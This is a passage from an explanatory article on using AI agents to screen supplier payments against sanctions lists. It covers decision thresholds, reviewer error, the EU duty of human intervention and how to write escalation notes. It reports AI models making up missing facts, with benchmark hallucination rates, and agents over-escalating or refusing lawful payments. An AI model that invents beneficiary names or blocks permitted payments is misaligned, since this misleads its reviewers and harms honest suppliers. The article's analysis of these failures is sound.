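Let *b* be the share of alerts that are real, *m* the share of listed parties that the model misses, and *e* the share of innocent parties that it escalates. The chance that a cleared alert is really a listed party is

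*bm* / (*bm* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *e*)).

The table applies this to 100,000 alerts and uses the costs above. It assumes that each missed party leads to one breach.

| | 1 alert in 1,000 is real | 1 alert in 100 is real |
|---|---|---|
| Listed parties among the alerts | 100 | 1,000 |
| Listed parties cleared by mistake | 2 | 20 |
| Chance that a cleared alert is a breach | About 1 in 47,000 | About 1 in 4,700 |
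| Cost of breaches and reviews with the model | About $1.1 million | About $8.3 million |
| Cost if people review every alert | $5 million | $5 million |

The model is equally accurate in both columns. When 1 alert in 1,000 is real, the firm saves almost $4 million by letting the model clear alerts. When 1 in 100 is real, the risk on each cleared alert exceeds the limit of 1 in 8,000, and the firm would do better to have people review every alert. The break-even point is about 1 real alert in 170.

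A firm therefore shouldn't apply a miss rate measured on ordinary customers to Orvessa, which belongs to a small and risky group of companies with a known blocked shareholder and an unexplained trust. Nobody seems to have published how often such a trust belongs to a blocked person, but presumably it's far more than 1 time in 1,000.

The same arithmetic is a reason not to let the model refuse payments. If 1 alert in 1,000 is real, only about 1 in 52 of the alerts it escalates concerns a listed party, and if 1 in 100 is real, about 1 in 6 does. Both shares are far below the 97.5 percent needed to justify a refusal on the model's suspicion alone.

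Corvane is a harder case than Orvessa because the agent knows of no blocked owner, only a holding company whose shareholders are not public. The agent should pay if 1 in 20,000 such companies belongs to a blocked person, but escalate if 1 in 500 does. There is no good data on which rate is closer to the truth, so the rule is least helpful when the invoice looks ordinary.

### The limit is not a permit to break the law

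Sanctions law doesn't let a firm pay a blocked company once in every 8,000 payments. Under strict liability each such payment is a violation, and a record showing that the agent estimated a 1 in 9,000 chance that the company was blocked would be no defence. Any firm that makes payments runs some risk of a breach, so it has to decide how to use its reviewers' time, and the limit helps it do that.

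OFAC seems to accept this in practice. It asks for risk-based controls, and in the March 2026 advisory it rejects a "one-size-fits-all" approach to its red flags. But it doesn't name an acceptable rate of breaches and probably never will.

The agent also has to abandon the rule once the evidence points to a blocked owner. Suppose that missing valves would shut the importer's factory at a cost of $1 million, and no reviewer is available before the deadline. An agent that compared *pL* with (1 − *p*)*F* would pay a company it thought 70 percent likely to be blocked. Doing that knowingly could turn a civil violation into a criminal one. An agent should have a fixed instruction never to pay in such a case, whatever the delay costs.

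*L* also depends on what the importer knows. The $50,000 row in the first table of costs matches the non-egregious base penalty for Corvane, and that figure might be fair if the importer had no reason for suspicion. But Orvessa's register lists a blocked shareholder. If the agent paid without asking about the trust, OFAC could more easily call the payment reckless, so a figure near the statutory maximum is more realistic.

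Repeated payments make the limit stricter. If the importer pays Orvessa every month and nobody reviews the decision for a year, one wrong decision causes 12 breaches. The agent should then clear Orvessa without a review only if the chance that the payments are prohibited is below 1 in 96,000.

*L* and *F* leave out other people's losses, as does a bank's calculation about a charity's transfer. These losses include the harm done when money reaches a sanctioned person and the unpaid wages at a small supplier. A firm that cares about either loss has to add it to the calculation.

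### Can an agent estimate the chance of a breach?

An agent's estimates are well calibrated if they match how often breaches happen. About 1 in 100 of the payments it gives a 1 percent chance of a breach should turn out to be breaches. If the agent puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 when it is really 1 in 1,000, it will skip a $50 review and make a payment with an expected cost of $400.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed different thresholds for different classes. Charoenphakdee and colleagues warn that probabilities are especially hard to estimate with deep neural networks, the technology behind language models.

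They avoid the problem by training a program to answer two yes-or-no questions instead of producing a number. For a payment, the questions would be whether the chance of a breach is above 1 in 8,000 and whether it is above 97.5 percent. If the program answers yes to the first and no to the second, it escalates.

Somebody still has to check that the program answers the question about the lower limit correctly. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 8,000 cleared payments are breaches, a firm would need to fully investigate who owns the payees in about 24,000 cleared payments and find no blocked company among them. Few importers have that many suppliers, and the investigations would cost far more than the reviews they were meant to avoid.

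*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) instead limits how often the program may decline to answer, arguing that exact probabilities are impossible to get in practice and that the costs of errors are usually unknown too. Any firm with a fixed number of reviewers sets a similar limit on escalations. But doubtful cases don't arrive evenly. In the week after OFAC lists dozens of new people, an agent that has used up its quota of escalations would have to guess.

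The agent can handle the Orvessa payment without estimating a probability. A firm can tell it never to pay without approval when a blocked person already owns part of the company and unidentified owners could bring the blocked share to 50 percent. This rule takes only simple arithmetic and covers the cases in which a wrong guess would look worst afterwards. It wouldn't help with Corvane, where the agent knows of no blocked owner.

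### Models that guess when they don't know

An agent may also make up the missing fact, which hides its uncertainty. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often models do this in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which covers factual questions in fields such as law, business and health. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and "I don't know" responses.

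OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59 percent at its highest effort setting, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had 55 percent, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort had the lowest rates, at about 4 percent each. Leading models therefore differ widely in how they behave when they don't know something.

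Models that know more still seem to guess when they don't know the answer. Gemini 4 Carbon led the test in October (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026), but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 now has the best overall score, 67, with 79 percent of its answers correct. The score appears to be the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. If so, Fable answered about 12 percent of the questions wrongly and gave partial answers or none to about 9 percent, so its hallucination rate would be between 50 and 65 percent.

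OpenAI's models have improved. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Those figures come from an older set of questions, so they aren't comparable with November's.

The test measures what models can recall, so its rates don't carry over directly to an agent that can read Orvessa's register and search for more documents. A model that has the documents and is clearly told that "unknown" is an acceptable answer should guess less. But no model is likely to have learned who the beneficiaries of a private trust are, and a busy reviewer could easily believe a plausible family name in the agent's report.

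A program can catch much of this. It can require the agent to cite the document and passage where a beneficiary's name appears, then check that the passage contains the name. It replaces any name without such a reference with "unknown".

A low hallucination rate is not enough by itself either. LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards, has the third-lowest rate at 8 percent. A model that knows very little can still get a low rate by declining to answer most of what it doesn't know.

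### Too much caution

Researchers have tested over-refusal of lawful payments much less. The closest evidence is Huyut's experiment, although its models could only escalate an alert, not refuse a customer. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash escalated 12.5 percent of the innocent customers who had triggered an alert, about 30 times as many as Gemma 4 31B, but it missed at least as many listed persons. A firm therefore can't assume that an agent that stops many lawful payments is good at stopping unlawful ones.

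Escalating an innocent supplier is a small mistake if someone reviews the case promptly, but it amounts to a refusal if nobody does. At DeepSeek's rate of unnecessary escalation, the average cost per innocent alert would be $6.25 if each review cost $50, but $250 if the firm turned those suppliers away.

A firm could test an agent for over-refusal with pairs of files that differ in one decisive fact. Both files might describe Orvessa, but in one the trust deed names the blocked man as a beneficiary, and in the other it names a local hospital, with solid evidence that he kept no interest. An agent that stops both payments is probably reacting to the trust itself, while one that releases both isn't reading the deed. A test made only of obvious cases would miss both mistakes.

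### What if the reviewer is wrong?

The rule so far applies when the reviewer is always right. Suppose instead that the reviewer wrongly approves a share *r* of the payments that are breaches, but never refuses a lawful one. Escalating then costs *c* + *prL*. The agent should pay if *p* is below *c*/((1 − *r*)*L*) and refuse if *p* is above (*F* − *c*)/(*F* + *rL*).

| Share of breaches the reviewer approves | Pay below | Refuse above |
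|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 8,000 | 97.5% |
| 2% | 1 in 7,840 | 19.5% |
| 20% | 1 in 6,400 | 2.4% |
| 50% | 1 in 4,000 | 1.0% |

The lower limit hardly changes, but the upper one falls sharply. If there is a 10 percent chance that Orvessa is blocked, the importer should escalate to a reviewer who approves 2 percent of breaches. With a reviewer who approves 20 percent, escalating has an expected cost of $8,050, compared with $1,800 for refusing. Poor review therefore lets some blocked suppliers through and also harms honest ones, because refusing them without review becomes cheaper than escalating.

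Reviewers fail for ordinary reasons. If 1 alert in 1,000 is real, the model in the earlier example escalates about 51 innocent parties for every listed one, and a reviewer could easily start approving them all. Bank of America's analysts let through payments that its filter had correctly flagged. A reviewer may also trust the agent's explanation too readily or, like IPI's lawyers, lack facts that only a colleague knows. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* warns that human oversight may fail to protect people and could even make things worse for them.

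Cheap reviews probably cost the firm more than they save. In the same example, about 1.9 percent of escalated alerts are real. Reducing the reviewer's error rate from 20 to 2 percent would save almost $1,400 per escalation on average, so the firm could spend many times the original $50 on a better review and still save money overall.

A firm can test its human reviewers as well as its models. It could add invented cases with known answers to the review queue and count the mistakes. To see whether reviewers defer to the agent, it could give two of them the same file, telling one that the agent recommends paying and the other that it recommends refusing. If decisions tend to follow the recommendation, the firm is paying for a human review that adds little protection.

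### The EU's duty of meaningful human intervention

The EU rule on human intervention in AI decisions comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), which applies to banks and certain other businesses from 10 July 2027. Paragraph 5 of its Article 76, *Processing of personal data*, lets them adopt decisions that result from automated processes or AI systems, on these conditions:

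- The system may use only data that the firm obtained under the regulation's chapter on customer checks.
- A decision to start, refuse or continue a business relationship must be "subject to meaningful human intervention" to ensure that it is accurate and appropriate. So must a decision to carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, or to tighten or loosen the checks on a customer.
- The customer can get an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except where it concerns a report of suspicions to the authorities.

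The duty applies to refusals as well as approvals, so a European bank can't let an agent alone turn customers away. That is better protection than Sergio Ramirez had at the car dealership. The article clearly covers closing an account, but it may not cover holding a single wire from an existing customer, because an occasional transaction is one outside a continuing relationship. An ordinary importer that runs its own payment agent would probably have no duty under the article.

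In a case like Heritage Trust, an agent would have needed the firm's email and calendars. Article 76(5)'s condition on data may stop the agent from using those records if a bank didn't collect them as part of its customer checks.

The paragraph doesn't define "meaningful" human intervention. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, has said that under the EU's general data protection law the person must have the authority and competence to change the outcome, according to the law firm DLA Piper. If regulators read the new duty the same way, a clerk who can only confirm the agent's choice wouldn't be enough. Even a reviewer with the authority to overrule the agent will approve many mistakes if they have only two minutes per case.

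It is also unclear whether reviewing a sample of cleared alerts, as Huyut recommends, would satisfy the duty. The regulation refers to "any decision" of the kinds it lists, so if clearing an alert counts as a decision to keep a customer, reviewing only a sample may not be enough.

### What to send the reviewer

Before it escalates, an agent should look into the problem itself, as Enzer and colleagues advise. A good escalation saves the reviewer from repeating that work and makes the remaining doubt easy to see. Suppose the agent's search shows that the trust bought its Orvessa shares from the blocked man two months before OFAC listed him. Its note might contain the following:

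| Part of the note | What it contains for Orvessa |
|---|---|
| Decision and deadline | Whether to pay $40,000 by Friday. The payment is on hold |
| Shareholders | Blocked man 30%, trust 25%, two engineers 45%, with the dated register attached |
| Calculation | 30% if no blocked person has an interest in the trust, 55% if the trust holds its shares for one |
| Question that decides the case | Who set up the trust, who benefits from it, and who can change its terms? |
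| Evidence of a link | The trust bought its shares from the blocked man shortly before his listing |
| Evidence against a link | A letter from the trustee that denies one but names no beneficiary |
| Searches that found nothing | Company registers, sanctions lists and news, with the search terms and dates |
| People to ask | The purchasing manager who visited Orvessa in the spring |

Searches that found nothing are easy to leave out, but the reviewer needs them to tell whether no link turned up or nobody looked for one. The agent should also ask for the beneficiaries' passport, tax or company registration numbers, not only their names. OFAC's list entries can include these numbers, which settle a possible match much faster than a name does.

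The agent's recommendation should come last, or stay hidden until the reviewer has formed a view. In the simulated stock market, one model approved more bad orders when it saw the trader's explanation, and people may well be influenced the same way.

The next step depends on the deed. If it shows that the trust holds the shares for the blocked man, blocked ownership probably reaches 55 percent. In that case, the importer must not pay Orvessa, should treat the $40,000 as blocked and report it, and needs a licence to settle the debt.

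If the deed and the sale records show that an unconnected family bought the shares at a market price, total blocked ownership is 30 percent and the 50 Percent Rule doesn't block the payment. The reviewer still has to check that the blocked man didn't sign the contract and that the money isn't going to him.

Orvessa might also refuse to produce the deed. The importer can then stop ordering from it, give OFAC the facts and apply for a licence to pay for the valves it already has. The importer would have been in a much better position if the agent had looked up the shareholders before placing the order, when refusing would only have meant taking the time to find another supplier.
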